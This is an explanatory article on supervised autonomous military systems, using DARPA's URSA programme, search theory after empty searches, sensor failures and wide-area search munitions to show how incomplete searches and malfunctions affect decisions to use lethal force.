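# Incomplete search and malfunction in autonomous systems under human supervision, and the decision to use lethal force

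## What is a supervised autonomous system, and in what ways can it fail?

A supervised autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Engineers describe the machine's part as a loop in which sensors collect data from the surroundings, software processes the data, the machine acts on the result, and the sensors then read the changed surroundings. Aircraft autopilots work this way, and so do some vehicles in deep water or outer space, where signals travel too slowly for a person to steer. Armed forces use such systems to search an area for threats and, in some weapons, to attack what they find. Where the machine only searches, a soldier or commander may still decide to kill based on its findings. That person depends on someone else's software, which may have skipped a street or used data from a broken sensor.

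Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States has used its own since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, and according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. Even specialists use the terms loosely. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writers routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

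### URSA, a search with a supervisor

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, designed one such system for city patrols in a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's official summary, *URSA*, the aim is to detect hostile people and positively identify them before any American soldier meets them, with humans making the final decision on how to respond.

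DARPA gave bidders an example, which appears in Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018). A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an intersection towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone flies over and plays a warning through a loudspeaker, and the person runs into a building. Later someone comes out of a different door at the far end and heads for the restricted area again. The system matches him to the first sighting and sends a second drone, which sets off a flash-bang at a safe distance to get his attention, plays a sterner warning and films him. His gait and direction do not change, even when a third drone flies in front of him and puts a harmless laser dot on him. URSA then alerts the supervisor, with a summary of what it observed, what warnings it gave, how the person reacted and where he is.

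Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, explained the reasoning in a Nextgov/FCW interview, *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* He used the example of a traffic checkpoint, where soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether a van approaching at 55 miles an hour holds explosives or children. They cannot know what the driver intends, so they put out a stop sign, then perhaps a flare, then warning shots, and treat each response as information. In Root's account, one ignored sign proves little, but a driver who ignores several has failed a number of tests.

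Suppose hostile people ignore a warning three times as often as innocent people do. One ignored warning then triples the odds that the person is hostile, and three multiply the odds by 27, but only if each warning is an independent test. A deaf man ignores all three spoken warnings for the same reason, so the second and third add no information. Root recognized this problem. He mentioned deafness and street noise, and proposed switching to a laser on the ground when a voice got no answer. He also mentioned anger, since the suspects who get angry under interrogation are often the innocent ones, and a man might throw a rock at a drone that flies close to him. Nobody knows the true ratio because, as Root said, there is very little data on how people respond to drones of this kind. He was not convinced the idea would work, but he thought somebody should try it.

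URSA also had a rule for when to involve a human. Root told Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* that the machine would work by itself where suspicion was low and revert to a "more human-in-the-loop mode" as suspicion rose. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020), written by members of the team that advised DARPA on URSA's law and ethics, added a second trigger, uncertainty about a person's status. The law of war requires soldiers to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian, so an uncertain system would have to ask its operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm.

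Both rules are sensible, but they depend on a figure that the machine computes. If the software never detects a man, or rates him as harmless with high confidence, neither rule brings him to anyone's attention. In DARPA's worked example, the supervisor gets the alert only after the flash-bang has gone off, which is hard to reconcile with Root's assurance to Nextgov/FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own".

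URSA's performance is not publicly known. Four companies shared $22.6 million for the first phase, and Root expected testing to begin in fiscal 2021. In April 2023 DARPA demonstrated the system to senior officers of the US military police. One of them, Colonel Jonathan Bennett, wrote that the group was "highly impressed" and was discussing using the system in a training exercise, but he gave no performance figures. No trial results appear to have been published since.

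The closest public evidence comes from other machines. Childers, Millemaci and colleagues (2022), in *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report*, had three companies use ground robots to spot people walking behind buildings, stepping out of shadow or standing at windows. They concluded that the technology was usable for limited surveillance and reconnaissance. In the urban runs, however, they had told the companies beforehand what would happen and let them adjust the zoom to suit, advantages they would not have against an enemy. By 2025 the US Army was testing small drones for infantry squads with a function called Smart Search. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes one exercise in which a drone took off, flew to the area, searched it and sent back the targets it had detected with no further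 human action. A squad leader liked being able to choose which target to nominate for attack. The article does not report how many targets the drone missed.

### From search to attack, and the person's place

Soldiers call the whole sequence from first sighting to attack a kill chain, or "detect-to-engage" sequence. It has six steps for present purposes:

1. Search: a sensor passes over the ground, the sky or a body of data.
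2. Detect: software picks something out from the background.
3. Classify: software assigns it to a kind, such as a tank, a tractor or a man with a rifle.
4. Report: the system passes the result to a person or to another machine.
5. Decide: somebody, or some program, settles whether to attack.
6. Act: the weapon fires.

Each step uses only the output of the step before it. A person who joins at the fifth step can reject a target that the machine has wrongly reported, but cannot recover one that the search never reached.

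A machine with a human in the loop may not act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, points out that Directive 3000.09 requires neither. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves senior officials to approve or reject new designs. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who picks the target. If a person picks it and then launches the weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though it may fly the rest of the way alone.

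In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) adapted a finer scale from research on how people supervise industrial machinery. Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose the target | Deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
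| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if there is time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Selects one target | Must approve before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects one target and will attack it | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects the target and attacks | Nothing | Unacceptable |

The first three levels keep a human in the loop, the fourth has a human on the loop, and the fifth has neither. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports and overlook what it doesn't. Level 4 adds a time limit and reverses the default, so the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. Sharkey argues that this reversal undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

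Some advocates of human control are less strict. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use nearly the same scale and would make levels 1 and 2 the default, but they would allow level 4 for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, because an incoming rocket leaves little time for deliberation and the weapon has a narrow task. They would require more human control over weapons that loiter, meaning that they circle over an area searching for a target.

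The scale sorts weapons mainly by who controls the attack, and much less by who checks the search. At level 2, an officer may carefully study every name or position on the list and still not know what is missing from it. Only Sharkey's level 1 addresses the search, by requiring full awareness of the target area at the time of the attack. That requirement is hard to meet if the machine is being used precisely because nobody can see the area.

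The supervised weapons now in service mostly have an easier search to perform than URSA did:

- Patriot, a US Army missile system on the ground, shoots down aircraft and missiles, and has an automatic mode for raids too large for its crew to handle.
- Aegis does a similar job for the US Navy's ships, and like Patriot it has a history of fatal accidents.
- Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship at close range and can run the whole chain from search to firing by itself.
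- Iron Dome intercepts rockets fired at Israel.
- MANTIS, a German gun system, protects bases against rockets and mortar shells.
- Active protection systems on tanks and other armoured vehicles shoot at incoming missiles.
- Some loitering munitions, which destroy themselves in the attack, look for the radio signature of enemy radars.
- Sentry guns at some borders pick out people by themselves but need a person's approval to fire, which puts them at level 3.

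The International Committee of the Red Cross surveyed autonomous weapons in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) and found that a human supervised nearly all of them in real time. Most guarded a fixed place, at sea or around a base, against projectiles or vehicles, and ran in autonomous mode for limited periods. A missile in an empty sky is easier to identify than a hostile man in a crowded street, because few other things share the missile's speed and shape, while the man may look like everyone else there.

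### How the search goes wrong

Directive 3000.09 lists what can cause a weapon to attack the wrong target. The causes, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 2012, include human error, failures in human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. It is more useful for a supervisor to sort failures by what the system did, and three kinds need to be distinguished.

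An incomplete search leaves places, people or records unexamined, or examines them too poorly to find what is there. In DARPA's example, the man left the building by a second door. If no sensor had covered that door, the system would have lost him even though every part was working. Walls, darkness, short battery life and a badly drawn search area also make searches incomplete.

A malfunction is a departure from the system's intended behaviour, caused by a fault in its hardware, software, data or communications. If the loudspeaker on the first drone had failed but the software had logged the warning as delivered, the supervisor would have received a record of a man ignoring two warnings, when only the second drone's warning had sounded.

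A system can also fail while working exactly as its designers intended, in conditions they did not foresee. Root anticipated deafness, noise and anger, but a person might ignore a drone for some other reason, and the software would then count his silence as evidence against him. An engineer who inspected the drone afterwards would find nothing broken. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon that passes every reliability test can still be unpredictable in a town it has never flown over.

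These kinds of failure overlap in practice. A camera malfunction leaves a search incomplete, and so does fog if the designers never tested the system in it. Classifying a failure matters mainly for choosing the remedy, because better maintenance will not fix a gap in the search plan.

Whatever the cause, the system can misjudge a person or object in two ways. It can fail to report a real threat (a miss) or report a threat where there is none (a false alarm). Designers can make one error less common by changing the level of suspicion at which the system reports, but this makes the other more common. Suppose ten of the thousand people in a district are hostile, and a system flags nine in ten of the hostile people and one in twenty of the rest. It will flag about 59 people, of whom 9 are hostile and about 50 are not. Given time, the supervisor may clear most of the innocent people by examining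 the reports, but will have no report on the tenth hostile person or on anyone in a street the drones never entered.

A silent failure triggers no alarm and leaves the supervisor's display looking normal. Misses and incomplete searches are silent unless someone has built in a way to reveal them. A malfunction may be visible to the supervisor, as when a drone disappears from the map, or silent, as with the dead loudspeaker.

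An incomplete search can endanger the people it finds as well as the soldiers who rely on it. In an example from Sharkey, an observer takes a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a quick look around would have shown that he was shooting at a wolf that was after his goats. Because the search missed the wolf, it produced a false alarm that might get the man killed.

### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC sets three conditions for useful supervision, all of which must hold at once. The operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link or a physical switch. A silent failure removes the operator's awareness, and an operator who does not know that anything is wrong has no reason to intervene, however much time remains.

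The ICRC's experts doubted that the conditions were enough even when a system met them. To judge when to step in, a supervisor needs some idea of what the machine is about to do, which requires a fairly predictable environment. A ship in open water has one more often than a patrol in a city. Operators also trust machines too much, or shift moral responsibility onto them. Stopping can also do damage. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing may crash it.

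## What does it prove when a search finds nothing?

A search that finds nothing makes it less likely that anyone is there. How much less depends on how thorough the search was and how likely it was beforehand that someone was there. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for rescue planners, calls an empty search a "negative clue". Such a search rules out an area only if it was certain to find whatever was there, which is seldom the case.

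Suppose a commander wants to strike a building. The law of war requires him to check for civilians first, so he sends in a small drone that searches by itself while an operator watches. Based on earlier intelligence, he estimates a 30% chance that civilians are inside. The drone flies its route, reports finding nobody and comes back. The arithmetic in this example applies to any search.

### Koopman's measure of a search

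The mathematics dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group wanted better ways to find hostile submarines. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician, set out the theory in a classified report of 1946. The Coast Guard applied it to rescue in the 1950s, and maritime rescue agencies around the world followed, according to Cooper, Frost and Robe (2003), in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*. ("SAR" is search and rescue.)

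Koopman began with a sensor moving in a straight line past an object. The lateral range, x, is the distance between them at their closest. The lateral range curve, p(x), gives the chance that the sensor detects the object at some point during the pass. For most sensors it is highest near the track and falls away on both sides. Adding up the curve over every sideways distance gives the sweep width:

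W = ∫ p(x) dx

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of searchers. One group finds everything within 50 feet on either side of its track and nothing beyond, so its sweep width is 100 feet. The other finds objects up to 100 feet away on either side, but only half of them. Its sweep width is also 100 feet, because half the objects in a 200-foot strip are as many as all the objects in a 100-foot strip. A planner can learn from the sweep width how much a sensor finds on average, but not where the gaps are.

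A detection in this theory includes recognition. If the drone's camera registers a warm shape and the software labels it a radiator, the search has missed a person. (The opposite mistake, a false alarm, can lead to an attack on the wrong thing.)

Coverage compares the area that a sensor effectively sweeps with the area it has to search:

C = W × distance travelled / area

If the drone has a sweep width of 2 metres and flies 300 metres in a building with 600 square metres of floor, its coverage is C = 2 × 300 / 600 = 1. It may still have crossed the hall twice and never entered a bedroom. Cooper and colleagues warn against taking a coverage of 1 to mean that the drone looked everywhere, as an operator who sees "coverage 1.0" on a screen might well do.

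### From coverage to a chance of detection

To turn coverage into a probability of detection, Koopman first considered a searcher who wanders. He assumed that the object stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and that the positions of different parts of the searcher's path are independent of one another. For simplicity, he also assumed that the searcher's sensor detects everything within half a sweep width of the path and nothing farther away.

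Cut the path, of length L, into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the chance that it passes over the object is WL/n divided by the whole area A, which is C/n. The chance that one piece misses is 1 − C/n, and the chance that all of them miss is (1 − C/n)ⁿ. With C = 1 this comes to 34.9% for ten pieces and 36.6% for a hundred, and as n grows it settles at e^(−C), or 36.8%. Therefore

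probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

At a coverage of 1, the drone has a 63% chance of finding a person who is there. This holds for almost any sensor, because sweep width is the only property of the sensor in the formula. Doubling the flying doubles the coverage to 2 but raises the chance of detection only to 86%.

A searcher who flies evenly spaced parallel tracks wastes less effort on ground already covered than one who wanders. With a perfect sensor and tracks exactly one sweep width apart, a coverage of 1 would find everything. Koopman modelled a more realistic case, a lookout in a patrol aircraft trying to spot a warship's wake. In his model, the chance of seeing the wake in any one glance is proportional to how large it looks, which shrinks with the cube of the distance. The probability of detection on evenly spaced tracks is then erf(½√π × C), where erf is the error function and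 C is the coverage. At a coverage of 1, this gives 79%. A wandering searcher would have to fly 56% farther, for a coverage of 1.56, to do as well.

The 79% figure is less reliable than its long use suggests. The U.S. Coast Guard guide says that the visual model has not been confirmed in any situation, that most of its assumptions are false for rescue at sea, and that it is generally too optimistic for small objects and poor conditions. A camera in a dark stairwell differs even more from the model's lookout over open water. Navigation errors and movement by the people sought also make coverage less even than planned. When the typical position error is at least as large as the sweep width, the guide recommends the random formula, even if the planned tracks are regular.

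For the building, 63% is the safer figure, though it is not a guaranteed minimum. Koopman's formula allows for random error, but a systematic error, such as a locked door on every floor, can make the search much worse.

### The building after an empty search

If 300 out of 1,000 buildings like this one are occupied, and the drone has a 63% chance of detecting someone in each occupied building, it will find people in about 190 and miss them in about 110. It will also report nobody in the 700 empty buildings. So 110 of its 810 reports of nobody, or about 14%, will come from occupied buildings. If the chance of detection is 79%, the drone will miss people in 63 buildings, and the share will be 63 out of 763, or about 8%.

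This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability on new evidence. If P is the chance beforehand and D the probability of detection, then

chance after an empty search = P(1 − D) / (1 − PD)

| Coverage | Detection, random path | People still inside | Detection, even tracks (visual model) | People still inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 21% | 47% | 19% |
| 1 | 63% | 14% | 79% | 8% |
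| 1.5 | 78% | 9% | 94% | 3% |
| 2 | 86% | 5% | 99% | under 1% |

The U.S. Coast Guard guide leaves out the division by 1 − PD when it updates its maps. In its example, an area has a 60% chance of holding the survivors, and the search has a 75% chance of finding them if they are there. After the search finds nothing, the guide lowers the area's figure to 15%, but the correct figure is 27%. The shortcut is good enough for choosing where to look next, because dividing every area's figure by the same number would not change their order. But a commander who used it to estimate the chance of civilians in the building would get 11% instead of 14%.

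When people are confident that something is in an area, they conclude too much from a search there that finds nothing. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, searchers believe there is a 90% chance that a missing person is in one part of the map and a 10% chance that he is in the rest. They search the likely part, with a 90% chance of finding him if he is there, and find nothing. There is still a 47% chance that he is in that part.

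All these results depend on the starting figure, and search theory offers little help in choosing it. The same 63% search would have left the commander at 36% if he had started at 60%, and at 2% if he had started at 5%. Cooper and colleagues quote Lawrence Stone, a leading authority on search, who complained that planners had no proven technique for getting such estimates from people. The 30% might come from a neighbour's report, a week of drone footage or a guess, and the formula would give the same result in each case.

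The chance of missing someone also rises with the number of people inside. If there are three people and the drone has an independent 79% chance of finding each, it will find all three only about 49% of the time (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79) and miss at least one about 51% of the time. So if the drone reports two people, there may still be a third inside.

If the three are huddled in one room, the drone will probably find all of them or none. The chance of missing at least one falls to 21%, but the chance of missing all three rises from 1% to 21%. An empty report is therefore strong evidence that there aren't three people scattered about the building, since it lowers the chance of that from 30% to 0.4%. It is much weaker evidence against three people hiding together, because the chance that they are there only falls from 30% to 8%.

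### Hiding places the sensor cannot see

So far we have assumed that the drone's sensor can reach every hiding place. Now suppose it can't reach half of them, such as cupboards, a cellar or the space behind a thick wall. The people in 150 of the 300 occupied buildings are then out of reach, and the drone finds people in only 63% of the other 150, or about 95 buildings. It misses them in the remaining 205. The chance that an empty report is wrong rises to 205 out of 905, or about 23%.

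Coverage calculated from floor area would still be 1.0, because the area and the flight path are the same. If the commander does not know about the cellar, he will calculate 14%.

Published detection rates can leave out the people who are hardest to find. Cooper and colleagues describe an aerial experiment, reported by Bownds, Harlan and colleagues in 1991, in which seven volunteers played unconscious people lying under cover. The searchers found none of them, and the experimenters left all seven out of the combined detection rate. That rate therefore applies only to people whom searchers had some chance of seeing from the air. Cooper and colleagues also found that textbooks on land search routinely gave a single detection rate for every kind of object, although a rate applies only to one object, one sensor and one set of conditions. Testing a drone on adults standing in lit rooms doesn't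 establish its detection rate for a child under a bed.

### Looking again

Sending the drone back is an obvious remedy. If the two searches are independent, the chance that both miss is the product of their chances of missing. Two flights that each have a 63% chance of detecting people who are inside will both miss them about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). Together they have an 86% chance of detection, and if both find nothing, there is a 5% chance that people are inside.

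But if the sensor can't see into half the hiding places, a second flight will miss anyone in them, just as the first did. The chance that someone is present is about 23% after one empty flight and 20% after two. More flights with that sensor can't bring it below 18%, which is the chance that remains when the visible half is certain to be empty.

Robot planners still assume that repeated looks are independent. In *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024) studied a robot that has limited time to search a set of places, such as rooftops after a disaster. If the sensor misses a target with probability β on each look, they put the chance of detection after b looks at 1 − β^b. The order of the looks then doesn't affect the chance of detection, and they prove that at least one optimal plan never returns to a place, because the robot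 can save travel time by doing all its looks there in one visit. The proof is correct, but such a plan has the robot repeat its looks within a single visit, when they are least likely to be independent.

Nguyen and Mirshak, who work on naval mine hunting at Canada's defence research agency, point out in *Modelling metrics for mine counter measure operations* (2014) that Koopman's widely used formula ignores the angle of view. To illustrate the problem, they put a pen on a Christmas tree and photographed it as they turned the tree about 30 degrees at a time. The pen was easy to identify in the first two photographs, difficult at 60 degrees and impossible at 90, and another photograph from 90 degrees would not have helped.

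In a simple version of Nguyen and Mirshak's model, a sensor is certain to detect a long object seen from the side and has no chance of detecting it end-on. If the object's orientation is unknown, one look has a 50% chance of detecting it on average. A second look raises this to 87.5% if taken at right angles to the first, and to 75% if taken from a random angle. A second look from the same angle raises it to 62.5% if the result of each look still depends partly on chance. If the second look merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 50%. Nguyen and Mirshak acknowledge that such a look adds no information, except perhaps by averaging out noise.

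The drone would therefore do better to look through the windows than to fly down the same corridor again. A different kind of sensor that could detect people in the cupboards and the cellar would help even more.

### When the sensor fails and the display does not change

Planners take sweep width from earlier trials because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, nobody can measure it at the time and place of a search. Software that calculates coverage during the flight would multiply the stored sweep width by the distance in the flight log, and a frozen camera would affect neither number.

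Suppose the camera freezes halfway through the flight, but the drone flies on and no alarm sounds, so nobody knows that the search is incomplete. The display shows a coverage of 1, but the true coverage is 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of detection. The drone finds people in 118 of the 300 occupied buildings and misses them in the other 182. The chance that an empty report is wrong is 182 out of 882, or about 21%, while the operator believes it is 14%.

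Flying in neat rows would not prevent this error. If the drone has the visual model's 79% chance of detecting people in the first half of the building and no chance in the second, because its camera has failed, the true chance that people are inside is again about 21%, and the operator believes it is 8%. Most of the remaining risk is in the second half, but he would have no reason to send the drone back there because his map shows both halves as equally well searched.

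Something similar happened in the search for Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone and colleagues (2014) recount how ships listened along the intended flight path for the flight recorders' beacons, which should send out a sound signal on contact with water, but heard nothing. Later sonar searches of the seabed also failed. Searchers found the wreck only in April 2011, after Stone's team had reviewed all the earlier evidence and drawn a new probability map.

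In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), the statistician A. H. Welsh inferred from the maps that the listening ships had probably covered the crash site. The beacons had failed without the searchers knowing. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) agrees that working beacons would very likely have led the ships to the wreck. It adds that, after hearing nothing, the searchers should have drawn a single map that allowed for both dead beacons and working beacons that the ships had missed.

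The same method works for the building. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the drone's sensor was dead from the start. A dead sensor finds nobody in any building, so an empty report is also some evidence that the sensor is dead. For the 63% search, allowing for this raises the chance that people are inside only slightly, from 14% to 16%. It matters more if the drone flies until its coverage is 4.6 and its expected chance of detection is 99%. The chance that people are inside is then 0.4% if the sensor certainly works, but 4.5% if there is a one in ten chance that it is dead, and more flying with the same sensor cannot bring that below 4%. As a search gets longer, malfunction accounts for more of the remaining risk, so after a long search the operator gains more by testing the sensor than by ordering another pass.

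### The believed and the true chance of detection

Even when the sensor works perfectly, the searcher's estimate of the probability of detection can be too high. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) proves several results about the gap between this subjective probability and the true one. The subjective probability averages the chance of detection over all the places the target might be, weighted by how likely the searcher thinks each place is. The true probability is the chance of detecting the target where it actually is, given the effort spent there. Nobody can calculate the true probability during a real search, because that would require knowing where the target is, as Hong noted in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023).

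Planners try to maximize the believed probability at every moment of the search, and so they spend more effort where they expect the target to be. Suppose the building has two wings of equal size. The planner thinks that anyone inside is twice as likely to be in the east wing as in the west, and has enough flying time to cover both wings at a coverage of 1. By Hong's formulas the best plan gives the east wing a coverage of 1.35 and the west wing 0.65. The believed chance of detection is 65%. If the people are in fact in the west wing, the true chance is 48%. (The inequality printed with Hong's example points the other way, but the formulas above it give this result.)

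The true chance of finding people can also be higher than the searcher believes, as it would be in the east wing, at 74%. A commander worried about killing civilians has more to fear when the true chance is lower than he believes. He could have the drone split its time evenly, which would give a 63% chance of finding people in either wing. This lowers the believed chance by only two percentage points and raises the true chance in the neglected wing by fifteen. Hong proves that the believed and true chances always agree if the searcher considers every place equally likely and the sensor works equally well in all of them.

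Hong shows that no plan that maximizes the true probability at every moment can be found in practice, because it would have to put all its effort where the target is, and the planner doesn't know where that is. But he also proves that under the planner's best plan, the believed and true probabilities both approach 100% as the search continues indefinitely.

That theorem requires that the searcher has not ruled out the target's actual location and that enough effort can find the target wherever it is. Hong also assumes that the searcher knows how well the sensor works. A cellar that the sensor cannot see into breaks the second condition, and a frozen camera breaks the assumption about the sensor. In either case, the software's estimate of the chance of finding the people inside can keep rising towards 100% while the true chance stays the same.

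## How does the risk of attacking the wrong thing grow as a weapon searches?

The drone in the building could fail only by missing people, but a weapon that attacks what it finds can also destroy the wrong thing. This risk grows with the area it searches, because each object that resembles its target is another chance to make that mistake.

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates how fast this risk grows. The three taught or studied at the Air Force Institute of Technology, a US military graduate school. Their model munition sweeps an area once, attacks the first object its software reports as a target, and destroys itself in the attack. In the simplest case, the area contains one target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and randomly scattered false targets. Kish's doctoral dissertation, *Establishment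 of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), counts non-combatants, decoys and objects of little military value as false targets. Kish imagined the headlines after such a weapon hit a school bus full of children, and noted that autonomy removes the human checks that crewed aircraft relied on.

### Fewer misses, more false reports

When the munition passes over an object, its software compares the image with a stored template and reports either a target or a false target. A table called a confusion matrix gives the chance of each result:

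| | The object is the target | The object is a false target |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a target | t | f |
| Software reports a false target | 1 − t | 1 − f |

A perfect sensor would have t = 100% and f = 0. A real one has a threshold, which is how closely an image must match the template before the software reports a target. With a lower threshold, the software will recognize a missile launcher half hidden by a tree, but it will also accept more buses. Kish and colleagues describe the trade-off with a curve:

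f = t / (100 − 99t)

The value 100 represents a sensor that discriminates well. With a value of 1, the 99 in the formula would become 0, and the sensor would do no better than chance. The value of 100 was assumed for the examples, not measured. On this curve, a sensor that recognizes half of real targets mistakes 1% of false targets for real ones, and one that recognizes 90% of real targets mistakes about 8%.

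### Getting past the false targets

The munition can hit its target only if it gets there without attacking something else first. Let N be the number of false targets expected in the whole area. By the time the munition has covered a fraction u of the area, it has passed uN false targets on average and would have reported ufN of them as real. The chance that it has reported none is e^(−ufN), by the same reasoning that led Koopman to his formula for a wandering searcher. Averaging over all the places where the target might be, and multiplying by the chance of recognizing it, gives

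chance of hitting the target = t × (1 − e^(−fN)) / (fN)

The munition attacks nothing if it fails to recognize the target and reports no false target. The probability of this is (1 − t)e^(−fN). In every other case it attacks a false target.

In their example, Kish and colleagues expect 25 false targets in the area. At the threshold that produces the most hits, the munition recognizes 72% of real targets and mistakes 2.5% of false targets for real ones. It then hits the target 54% of the time and attacks a false target 32% of the time. If the planner caps false target attacks at 20%, the munition hits the target at most 48% of the time, and more flights end with no attack.

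A sensor that misses fewer targets can make the weapon less likely to hit its target. If the software recognized 90% of real targets, the formulas give a 38% chance of hitting the target and a 61% chance of attacking something else, because the munition would usually destroy itself in a mistaken attack before reaching the target.

Sometimes no threshold meets a commander's requirements. In a hypothetical case in Kish's dissertation, a commander wants a more than 50% chance of attacking a target in a heavily defended area and a less than 30% chance of attacking a false target. His analysts try vehicles with one, two, three and five warheads and find that none meets both limits. He can relax one of the limits or decide not to launch.

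Kish and colleagues also let the threshold change during the flight. If the planner cares only about hitting the target, the best schedule requires less evidence as time runs out, since a munition that lands unused achieves nothing. Shortly before the end, the software would report every object as a target, a tactic they call "go for broke". In this example, varying the threshold improved the chance of a hit by 3.4% at most. A tight cap on false target attacks keeps the threshold nearly constant. Without such a cap, an average risk per minute would understate the danger in the last minutes.

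### Doubling the area

Kish and colleagues did not calculate the effect of changing the area while keeping the threshold fixed. The figures below come from putting other values of N into their formulas, keeping the density of false targets the same and assuming the target is always somewhere in the area.

| Area | False targets expected | Hits the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
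|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12.5 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Original | 25 | 54% | 32% | 15% |
| Double | 50 | 41% | 51% | 8% |
| Four times | 100 | 26% | 72% | 2% |

When the search area doubles, the munition goes from being more likely to hit its target to being more likely to hit something else, even though its sensor is no worse.

The table assumes that the target is there and the sensor can see it. If the intelligence was wrong and the original area holds no target, or if the target is inside a barn, the chance of a false target attack is 47% instead of 32%, because the munition never hits the real target, which would end its flight. An incomplete search therefore endangers bystanders, since a munition that has passed its target flies on over more false ones.

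A malfunction can raise the risk of attacking a false target more than a larger search area does. Kish and colleagues say that how well the sensor tells real targets from false ones depends on speed, altitude and angle of view. Suppose a faulty altimeter makes the munition fly too high, and the 100 in the curve falls to 10 (with 9 in place of 99). If the software still recognizes 72% of real targets, it mistakes 21% of false targets for real ones. The munition then hits its target 14% of the time and attacks a false target 86% of the time. A supervisor who had only the specification would still expect it to hit its target 32% of the time.

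The munition destroys itself, so it can make only one mistake, while a drone that carries several missiles or sends coordinates to other weapons can make many. Kish treats a drone that only reports targets as one with unlimited warheads, assuming that somebody will attack whatever it reports. With the original threshold and 25 false targets, such a drone would cause an average of 0.64 false target attacks per sweep. This average doubles whenever the area doubles, and has no upper limit.

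### What a veto is worth

This model has no supervisor, but it is easy to add one who reviews each report before the munition attacks. If she stops half the false reports and none of the true ones, f halves and t stays the same. The next table gives the results for the original area, again calculated from the formulas of Kish and colleagues.

| Supervisor | Hits the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
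|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 32% | 15% |
| Stops half the false reports | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Stops four in five false reports | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Tosses a coin over every report | 31% | 23% | 46% |

A good supervisor also makes the weapon more effective, because a munition that she stops from attacking a bus can go on to find the launcher. But false target attacks can fall even when the supervisor has no skill. The supervisor who tosses a coin lowers them from 32% to 23% because she stops half of all attacks, right and wrong.

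The formulas depend on f and N only through their product. A supervisor who stops half the false reports therefore has the same effect as halving the search area, provided the target is in the half that remains. If a commander doubles the area because the supervisor is there, the chance of a false target attack returns to 32%.

The supervisor's accuracy depends on how long she can look. Park, Kalyanam and colleagues (2011), in *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, studied drones that patrol a perimeter and circle over the site of each alert while an operator watches the video. They treat the operator as another sensor, with his own confusion matrix. He is right half the time about both threats and false alerts before he sees any video. His accuracy rises to 78% after one unit of viewing time and 89% after two, and levels off at 95%. These figures are assumed, not measured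 from real operators. With no viewing time, he does no better than the coin-tosser in the table. With one unit of time for each report, he would cut the munition's false target attacks to 9% and leave its hits at 53%.

Even with 95% accuracy, most positive verdicts can be wrong when real threats are rare. Park and colleagues assume that 1% of alerts are real, the same rate as in the district where ten people in a thousand were hostile, so only about one in six of the operator's positive verdicts would be right.

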